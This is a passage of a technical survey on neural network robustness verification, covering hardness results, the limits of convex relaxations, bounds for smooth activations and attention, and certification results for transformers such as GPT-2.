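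Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, found that SDP-CROWN works well mainly on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is very narrow in some direction, the enclosure adds many values that the layer cannot produce. Their method keeps the tilted shape and optimises the slopes of the lines to suit it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that were not trained to have small Lipschitz constants, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

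## Theorems on what cannot be computed cheaply or bounded tightly

Bounds for multilayer perceptrons have become steadily tighter, but every fast one is still loose on some networks. One reason is that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can answer every robustness question exactly. Convex relaxations are also limited because they can discard information that no amount of computation recovers.

### Encoding a logic problem in a network

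A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the length of its description. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

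3SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause, where each clause has a form like "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃".

In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. If the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball and the allowed outputs are margins of at most zero, the existence of such an input means that the decision changes somewhere in the ball. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

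One half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, but they did not explain why a vector of real numbers should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are on. For a fixed pattern the network is affine, so a linear program can find a suitable input or show that the pattern has none.

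The other half has to translate any 3SAT formula into a network. The main obstacle is that a network's inputs can take any real value, while a logical variable is only true or false. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons, called a gadget, that was meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with an output between 0 and ε.

For ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, however, both terms are zero, so the gadget accepts 0.2. In fact it accepts every x between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange give a different fix:

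bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

This equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

A single hidden layer is enough for the whole translation. Each clause gets one neuron. For "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" it is

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which outputs 1 at (0, 1, 0), the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 at the other seven. With n variables, the network computes

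F(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − the sum of the clause neurons.

For inputs between 0 and 1, each absolute value is at most ½ and the clause neurons can only lower the total, so F is at most n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

To turn this into a question about an exact radius, let the margin be n/2 − F. At the point (½, …, ½) every term of F is zero, so the margin is n/2. The inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around that point. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the margin falls to zero at a corner of the ball. Otherwise it stays positive throughout the ball. An algorithm that computed exact radii quickly would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

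### Which restrictions help

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when the weights and biases take only three values (zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number).

Shrinking the ball doesn't make the problem easier in general either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for one hidden layer, one output and any region of inputs that contains an open set. A tiny region around zero can be as hard as the whole space when the network has no biases, because halving the input then halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points as close to zero as we like.

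The result is stated as coNP-hardness because proving robustness means showing that no violation exists. An activation pattern is a short certificate of a violation. Nobody knows a certificate of robustness that is always short, and none exists if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant. On a perturbation ball, only the unstable neurons, those that can switch between active and inactive within the ball, need to be split into cases. With k unstable neurons, this takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10³⁰ for k = 100. A large network can therefore be easy to verify on a ball with few unstable neurons.

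Having few inputs makes a network easier to verify as long as it is shallow. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, so 1,000 neurons with two inputs divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. Solving one linear program per region is feasible. With n neurons per layer and d inputs, each further hidden layer can multiply the number of regions by about nᵈ.

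Exhaustive search of this kind is essentially optimal for Lipschitz constants under the exponential time hypothesis, and Froese and colleagues prove the same for verification. Their proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every pair. The network has one input per colour, and each node has a whole number as its label. The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

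- For each colour, the input produces a spike when it equals the label of a node of that colour.
- For each pair of colours, the sum of the two inputs produces a spike when it equals the sum of two labels whose nodes share an edge.

With labels such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, no two pairs have the same sum, so a sum identifies its edge. For three colours, the output reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if the three nodes exist and at most 5 if they do not. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the time needed to find such a group of k nodes grows in proportion to k. Since k is also the number of inputs, verification time must grow in the same way.

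Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with one input, when the number of layers can grow. Depth can produce many linear pieces with only a few neurons per layer. For example, the function 1 − |2x − 1| folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and applying it k times gives 2ᵏ pieces.

### Approximating the radius

A certified radius can be useful without being exact, so we might accept a fast algorithm that always returns at least, say, half the exact radius. Weng and colleagues proved that, for ℓ1 perturbations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the exact one unless P = NP. Here n is the number of neurons, and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't give a factor for a network of a particular size, but for scale, ln n is about 9.2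 when n is 10,000.

The proof uses set cover, the problem of covering every element with as few sets from a collection as possible. Under the exponential time hypothesis, for some small enough positive c, even an algorithm that takes 2^(nᶜ) steps cannot give this guarantee.

Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any factor, however large, is NP-hard. Such an approximation must distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. The same reasoning applies to radii in any norm if we include networks whose decision never changes. Take a network h without biases and let the margin be 1 − h(x), which equals 1 at x = 0. If h is never positive, the radius at 0 is infinite. If h is positive at some input, scaling up that input eventually brings the margin down to zero, so the radius is finite. An algorithm that approximates the radius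 within any guaranteed factor must therefore distinguish these two cases.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that there is no general guarantee that small random changes to a network's weights make exact verification fast on average, even though worst-case networks rely on carefully chosen weights. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming can take exponential time on contrived problems but is fast on average after a little noise is added.

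In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. He proves that no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time for every choice the adversary can make, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly with only a small chance of error.

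Sälzer and Lange's translation of 3SAT would not prove this, because one false clause lowers the output by a fixed amount, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

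His network uses four ReLUs per clause. Three of them, one for each variable, add ⅓ if the variable's value makes the clause true. The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one variable does this, so a true clause adds ⅓ and a false one adds 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never produce a larger output than the nearest true/false assignment. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for a formula in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true at once. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 away from each. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, and it makes the answer wrong with probability at most e^(−m/8).

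The argument works only for small noise, because at twice this level the bound on the average shift would exceed m/60. Like the other hardness results, the theorem is about the worst case and does not establish how hard the problem is for typical trained networks.

### The single-neuron barrier

The hardness theorems do not rule out relaxations that are fast but inexact. Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how tight a large family of these relaxations can be. The family includes Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. Its members keep the affine maps exact, take lower and upper limits for every hidden neuron as given, and replace the graph of each ReLU with a convex region that contains it. Since the triangle is the smallest such region for one ReLU, no other choice of regions can give a better bound on the margin than using the triangle for every ReLU.

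This follows from the definition of the triangle. Salman and colleagues also rule out a less obvious way to get a tighter bound, which starts from the exact problem without relaxing any ReLU. It drops each constraint h = ReLU(z) and instead adds the difference h − ReLU(z), times a multiplier, to the objective. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues prove that the best of these bounds equals the triangle's.

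With the Lagrange multipliers fixed, each neuron contributes a term of the form μz − λReLU(z), which is a linear function of the point (z, ReLU(z)) on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it, and for the ReLU's graph that region is the triangle. The dual therefore relaxes the problem even though we did not add a relaxation explicitly.

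The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate groups of neurons, with the smallest convex region for each replacing the triangle. It does not cover the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, bounds based on Lipschitz constants, or branch and bound. In the running example, the semidefinite relaxation and the exact Lipschitz constant both certify a larger radius than the triangle. A later section covers experiments on how much the barrier limits certification of trained networks.

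### Functions that intervals can and cannot represent

Different networks can compute the same function and still have different bounds, so a loose bound may result from the particular network rather than the function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the relaxation finds the true minimum and maximum of the output on every box of inputs.

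Even for |x|, no ReLU network gives exact bounds under interval bound propagation (IBP), a result Baader and colleagues credit to Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022). For x between −t and t, the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ranges from 0 to t. IBP bounds each ReLU separately by t and adds the two bounds, which gives an upper bound of 2t.

Every ReLU network that computes |x| has this error. For small enough t, only neurons whose input is exactly 0 at x = 0 can switch on or off between −t and t. Let a neuron's rise be the distance from its value at x = 0 up to its IBP upper limit, and its fall the distance down to its lower limit. The rise over the whole interval is the sum of the rises over the left and right halves, and the same is true of falls. This holds for the input x, and affine maps and ReLUs preserve it. Since |x| rises by t on each half, IBP's upper limit for the whole interval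 is at least 2t, while the true maximum is t.

This argument does not apply to functions that only rise or only fall, and Baader and colleagues show that IBP can bound all such piecewise linear functions exactly. Their network adds up steps that are flat, then rise, then stay flat. All the steps reach their highest values at the same end of the interval, so the sum of their upper bounds is the network's exact maximum.

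Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, some ReLU network has IBP limits within ε of the function's true range on every box. This is compatible with the result about |x| because that result allows no error.

A network for |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 shows how both can hold. Cut |x| into K horizontal slices of height 1/K, and compute slice k, for k = 0, …, K − 1, as

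1/K − ReLU(1/K − ReLU(x − k/K) − ReLU(−x − k/K)).

The slices add up to exactly |x|. IBP still counts the left and right halves separately within each slice, but the outer ReLU caps the slice at 1/K. Only the highest slice that |x| reaches can have an error, and that error is at most 1/(2K). With ten slices and x between −0.25 and 0.25, the true maximum is 0.25, and IBP gives an upper limit of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the obvious network. When t is close to zero, IBP must still give 2t instead of t, but the difference is tiny.

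Ten slices need 30 neurons for a function that two neurons can compute, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take 1,500. The approximation theorem also does not establish whether training would find such a network.

### Functions that the triangle can and cannot represent

The triangle bounds |x| exactly when the network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −t and t, the upper lines of the two ReLUs are (x + t)/2 and (−x + t)/2, which sum to t. Baader and colleagues prove that both linear bound propagation and the triangle can bound every convex piecewise linear function of one input exactly. Linear bound propagation with every lower slope set to 0 does this for only one network of the standard one-layer form. The triangle does it for every choice of the direction in which each ReLU opens, and the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

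With two inputs, the triangle fails on a very simple function, the maximum of x₁ and x₂. One ReLU computes it:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For inputs between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1 and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The bound on the output is therefore (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1. The function never decreases when either input increases, so its exact maximum is easy to find by evaluating it at (1, 1).

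Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. Such a network has finitely many regions, so the line x₁ = x₂ contains a point around which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. They show that near this point the whole network can be replaced by a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening the triangle's bounds. The only such function that equals the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its upper bound on a small square around the point is too high by half the side length.

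The table shows whether some network gives exact bounds on every box. In the last column, the relaxation treats several neurons or several of their inputs together.

| Function | IBP | Linear bound propagation | Triangle | Joint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, only rising or only falling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One input, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One input, any piecewise linear | no | left open | left open | yes |
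| max(x₁, x₂) | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" does not mean that certification fails, since a loose bound on the margin can still be positive.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation constrains a ReLU's output using only that ReLU's own input, while a joint relaxation can also use other quantities in the same layer. For the maximum on the unit square, the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds because x₁ is at most 1, and it gives an upper bound of 1 on the maximum. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example and extends it to any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two at a time.

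The same idea gives the exact radius in the running example. In the ball of radius 5/6 around (1, 1), both inputs lie between 1/6 and 11/6. The second neuron's output h₂ satisfies

h₂ ≤ 0.2 − 0.2x₁ + x₂.

Checking the four corners is enough, because h₂ is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is linear. The first neuron stays on throughout the ball, so

g = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ ≥ 1.2x₁ − 0.2.

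This is positive for every x₁ above 1/6, so no perturbation smaller than 5/6 changes the decision. At (1/6, 1/6) the margin is zero, so 5/6 is exact.

For any network with one hidden layer, the tightest convex relaxation of the whole layer gives exact bounds. This relaxation is the layer's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every input-output pair the layer can produce. The network's output is linear in the layer's inputs and outputs, so its minimum over the hull is its true minimum.

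Mao and colleagues prove that this stops working with a second hidden layer. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0) and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2), so any convex set containing both values of u also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces that midpoint, because u₁ and u₂ add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1, so a margin defined as the output minus ½ would be at least ½ everywhere. The relaxation would still allow a margin of −½, so it could not certify that the margin is positive.

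Relaxing several consecutive layers together would fix this example, but not every network. Mao and colleagues consider relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, short of all of them. For any such relaxation, they add layers that copy their inputs until no group of layers relaxed together spans both parts of the network. Scaling the output weights then makes the error arbitrarily large. They call this the universal convex barrier, extend it to sigmoid and tanh, and have verified their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

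They also prove that, for any network and any single convex polytope of inputs, some equivalent network has exact bounds under the whole-layer relaxation. The construction appends neurons that clip the output to its true range, so one has to know that range beforehand.

Mao and colleagues contrast this with the triangle relaxation's failure on the maximum, but the comparison is uneven because the triangle theorem requires one network to have exact bounds on every box, while the clipping theorem lets the network depend on the region. With one fixed region, clipping is enough for even IBP to give exact bounds. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) computes the maximum on the unit square, and IBP gives its exact range there, [0, 1]. The advantage of joint relaxations is that they bound the unclipped maximum exactly on every box.

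Mao and colleagues prove that in branch and bound, the joint relaxation of a whole layer never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation under the worst order of splitting, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. However, each case takes longer to bound.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only a small set of neurons and use single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose the set with branch-and-bound rules for picking the next neuron to split, since those rules are designed to find neurons with loose bounds. On fully connected MNIST networks, adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more problems and cut its running time by 17%.

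### Where each limit enters

The exact radius of a linear classifier takes one division to compute. The table shows what happens in the worst case for an ℓ∞ ball as parts are added to the classifier step by step.

| Network | Exact answer | IBP | Triangle | Whole-layer hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One affine map | formula | exact | exact | exact |
| Several affine maps, no ReLU | formula | loose | exact | exact |
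| One ReLU plus a linear term | two linear programs | loose | loose | exact |
| One hidden layer, many ReLUs | NP-hard | loose | loose | exact |
| Two or more hidden layers | NP-hard | loose | loose | loose |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) becomes loose even without a ReLU, as soon as two intermediate values share an input. The triangle relaxation becomes loose with a single ReLU if the output also depends on the inputs other than through that ReLU. NP-hardness requires many ReLUs, because each unstable one can double the number of cases, but it requires depth only if the number of inputs is fixed. The convex hull of a whole layer becomes loose only when a second nonlinear layer follows, because the first layer's possible outputs may not form a convex set.

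The hull in the fourth row gives the exact answer to an NP-hard problem, so no algorithm can always compute and use it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The triangle's linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but it does not guarantee the exact answer.

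## Deriving bounds for smooth activations and attention

Backward substitution also works unchanged for convolutions and average pooling, because both are affine maps. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and average pooling replaces a patch of values with its mean. Nonlinearities other than ReLU need new bounding lines, and attention also needs bounding planes.

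### Tangents and chords

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and tanh are S-shaped, convex for negative z and concave for positive z. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. A chord joins the two ends of the curve over this range. In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues choose the lines according to the signs of l and u:

| Range of z | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point of the range | chord |
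| u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent at any point of the range |
| l < 0 < u | from the left end, touching the curve at some d ≥ 0 | from the right end, touching the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

In the last row, a binary search finds d. If the touching point falls outside the range, the chord replaces the line. For tanh between −1 and 2, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has slope 0.82.

Backward substitution uses these lines in the same way as the ReLU's lines. However, tanh is curved almost everywhere, so every neuron whose input can vary adds some error, not only the unstable ones as with ReLU.

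Splitting into cases also helps less than it does for ReLU, where splitting at 0 makes both halves exact. For tanh between 0 and 2, the chord lies up to 0.28 below the curve. Splitting the range at 1 reduces this gap to 0.08 on the left half and 0.04 on the right, and further splits shrink it but never remove it. The midpoint is not always the best place to split, so Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose split points in advance to minimise the area between the bounding lines and store them in a lookup table. On a network with sine activations and four layers of 100 neurons, their branch and bound raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

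### The best tangent depends on the rest of the network

For a concave curve, the upper line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve is the tangent at the midpoint of the range. This is because the area under a line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, and an upper line must be at least as high as the curve there. As with ReLU, the line with the smallest area may not give the best bound on the margin.

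Take tanh(z) with z between 0 and 2, and compare two margins, −tanh(z) and z − tanh(z). Both need an upper line for tanh.

| Tangent at | Lower bound on −tanh(z) | Lower bound on z − tanh(z) |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | −2 | 0 |
| z = 1 (smallest area) | −1.18 | −0.34 |
| z = 2 | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| True minimum | −0.96 | 0 |

The first margin is lowest at z = 2 and the second at z = 0, and in each case the tangent at that point gives the exact minimum. A rule based only on the neuron must choose the same tangent in both cases, because they differ in how z affects the margin through a path outside the neuron.

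A search over the lines has to keep each of them valid. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, choose a slope m first and then shift the line up until it clears the curve. For an activation f, the required offset is

b(m) = the maximum of f(z) − mz for z between l and u.

If the intercept is the maximum of σ(z) − mz over the range [l, u], every slope m gives a valid upper line for the activation σ, so gradient descent can adjust the slopes freely. For tanh, the maximum occurs at l, at u, or where the curve has slope m, which is at z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). With m = 0.42 and the range from 0 to 2, the candidates are 0, 1 and 2. The largest value is 0.34, at z = 1, so the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint of the range.

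Some activations, including the GELU used in many language models, have no formula for the points where the curve has a given slope. For these, Kern and colleagues enclose the curve between two piecewise linear functions once, before the search begins, and shift the line against those functions instead of the curve. Earlier methods had to prove each new line valid from scratch, which made gradient search too slow. The new method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing tools. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the same approach, fixing the slope and then shifting, to functions of several variables.

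### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, each represented by a vector. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. Three affine maps turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by a constant. For each token i, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

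Perturbing the tokens can change both the query and the key, so the attention score contains products of two uncertain numbers, whereas a multilayer perceptron multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights.

To bound a product xy, suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂. The differences x − l₁ and y − l₂ are then non-negative, and so is their product. Expanding (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound on xy. The other three pairs of differences give the remaining McCormick inequalities:

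xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂

xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂

For example, let x lie between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. The lower planes for the product xy are 2x + y − 2 and 4x + 3y − 12, and the upper planes are 4x + y − 4 and 2x + 3y − 6. At the centre (2, 3), the product is 6, both lower planes give 5 and both upper planes give 7. At the corner (3, 4), the product is 12. The second lower plane is exact there, but the first gives only 8.

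The derivation also shows that the first lower plane is too low by exactly (x − l₁)(y − l₂). This error is largest at the far corner, where it equals the product of the two widths, here 2 × 2 = 4. Taking the larger of the two lower planes at each point reduces the worst error to a quarter of that. In both cases, doubling both widths quadruples the worst error, and if either width is zero the bound is exact, since the layer is then affine. The error is therefore small for very small perturbations but grows quickly once earlier layers have widened the ranges. A score also sums one product per query coordinate, so the errors of these products add up.

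Linear bound propagation can carry only one lower plane per product. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, looked for the plane with the smallest volume between it and the surface. The two lower planes tie, so they always used the first. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between them using the ReLU derivation. If P₁ and P₂ are the two planes, the larger is

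max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line, whose slope α is between 0 and 1, gives the lower bound (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂. This bound is valid for every α in that range, and the same gradient search that tunes ReLU slopes can tune α.

However, no mixture of the planes can recover a dependence between x and y. Suppose both equal t, which lies between −1 and 1. The planes become −2t − 1 and 2t − 1, and the best mixture proves only that t² ≥ −1. Attention has this problem because queries and keys depend on the same perturbed tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each score as a quadratic polynomial in the perturbation and bounds it directly, using the fact that a square cannot be negative. The polynomial is exact if no normalisation layer comes before the product.

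### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax divides e^s for each score s by the sum of these exponentials. Shi, Zhang and colleagues bound it in steps. They bound the exponential and the reciprocal between a chord and a tangent, then use the planes for a product. Because softmax divides by the sum, the lower bound on the sum must stay positive. The tangent to e^s at d is positive at the lower limit l only if d < l + 1.

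This can make the bound very loose. For a score s between 0 and 6, the midpoint tangent is negative at s = 0, so the method uses the tangent at s = 0.99. At s = 6, that line reaches only 16, while e⁶ is 403.

The step-by-step bounds also don't use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.15 and 0.4. The ranges alone allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the first and third add up to at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4 and the first is always the largest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues keep this constraint. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds softmax as a whole instead of in steps, and its linear bounds verified clearly more of 500 MNIST images on small attention networks than existing bounds did.

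Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Bounding the standard deviation from below requires a linear lower bound on each squared deviation, and the only safe one is zero if the deviation can change sign. When many deviations can change sign, the lower bound on the divisor is close to zero, so the bound on the output becomes very large. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the division from their networks. For one-layer models trained on Yelp reviews, this raised the average certified ℓ2 radius from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.5%. Liu and colleagues also omit the division in their standard models.

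### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, bounded above by the product of its layers' norms, though this bound may be loose. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded.

Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show why. Let them be 0, t and −t, and let the score of token j for token i be xᵢxⱼ. All the scores for the first token are zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is their mean, 0. Moving the first token slightly away from 0 shifts weight toward one of the distant tokens and away from the other. The slope of the output is

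1/3 + (2/3)t²,

where the second term is the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100, so no finite constant covers every t. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not help.

A certificate for one perturbation ball doesn't need a global Lipschitz constant, since the slope is bounded on any bounded set of inputs. But the bound depends on the set, and according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), known bounds on the local Lipschitz constant of attention grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs.

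Layer normalisation keeps the inputs bounded. Before the learned rescaling, none of a token's d normalised coordinates can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, which is about 28 for the smallest GPT-2 model, where d = 768. But the normalisation is steep when a token's coordinates are nearly equal. With 10⁻⁵ added to the variance to avoid division by zero, the slope can reach 1/√(10⁻⁵), or about 316. The overall Lipschitz constant is therefore finite, but possibly too large to certify anything useful.

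Kim and colleagues instead change the attention scores to negative squared distances between queries and keys, so distant tokens receive almost no weight. In the three-token example with t = 10, the slope falls from 67 to about 1. They also have to use the same matrix for queries and keys, because otherwise the constant can still be infinite. For N tokens, their bound on the constant grows roughly like log N in ℓ∞ and √N log N in ℓ2.

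### Transformers certified so far

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in 2020. Their main models classified reviews as positive or negative and had up to three layers, four attention heads per layer and 256 coordinates per token. They perturbed the vectors of one or two words. The table gives average ℓ2 radii for perturbing one word, over ten correctly classified Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the decision.

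| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The interval bounds are useless even with one layer, and they shrink by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. The linear bounds cover about half the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer, but only 7% with three. The drop was smaller on SST, a set of film-review sentences, where the linear bounds still covered 29% with three layers. The last column considers only real words, so the exact radius may be smaller than the distance listed there, and the bounds may be closer to it than these percentages suggest.

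Attention also makes backward substitution slower, because every output token depends on every input token. Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore carried linear bounds forward through the attention layers and used backward substitution elsewhere. On smaller Yelp models, this cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds with almost the same radii. They considered pretrained models such as BERT too hard to verify tightly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, and searches for the exact radius instead of bounding it. Liu and colleagues describe this exact search as less scalable.

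By 2026, Liu and colleagues had certified six-layer models with 512 coordinates per token and TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. They perturbed one word's vector and measured the change in the ℓ1 norm. Tuning α made little difference with one layer, but with six it gave radii up to 3.6 times as large as those of the 2020 method. The search took 974 seconds on average for the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 for the older method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few other words, so such a certificate may be of little use for judging robustness to actual word substitutions.

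Vision transformers in this field are also still small. The one in the 2026 verification contest has three attention heads and a reduced number of layers because its designers considered ordinary vision transformers too difficult, Ladner and colleagues report.

In 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues analysed the largest models so far, two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They perturbed every token at once by up to 0.001 or 0.002 in ℓ∞, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For the larger model, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. Sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases.

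These figures are weaker evidence than the others. To get past the first layer, the method approximates the network by its slope at the input and adds an allowance for the error. In practice it estimates this allowance from samples, so the true error could be larger, even though the method multiplies the estimate by 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but this does not prove that the bounds hold.

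The first-layer results don't depend on sampling, but they concern where a head attends rather than what the model outputs. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the small GPT-2 that attend to a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues proved that one of them keeps its most-attended token under perturbations of up to 0.0005 on all 60 test prompts. They could prove this for the other head on only one prompt.

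## Measurements of how linear a network is near an input

The way to estimate a network's robustness with the least computation is to apply the formula for linear classifiers, dividing the margin at the input by the dual norm of the margin's gradient there. This takes one forward and one backward pass. If networks were linear over the distances that matter, this estimate would be exact and the bounds for multilayer perceptrons would be unnecessary.

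In the running example, the estimate at (1, 1) is 1, the radius of the affine function x₁ + x₂. The exact radius is smaller, 5/6, because the estimate leaves out the second neuron, which switches on before the input reaches the decision boundary. For example, at (0.1, 1), which is 0.9 away, the neurons receive 1.1 and 1.3, so the margin is −0.2 and the network classifies the point as B.

### The linear explanation

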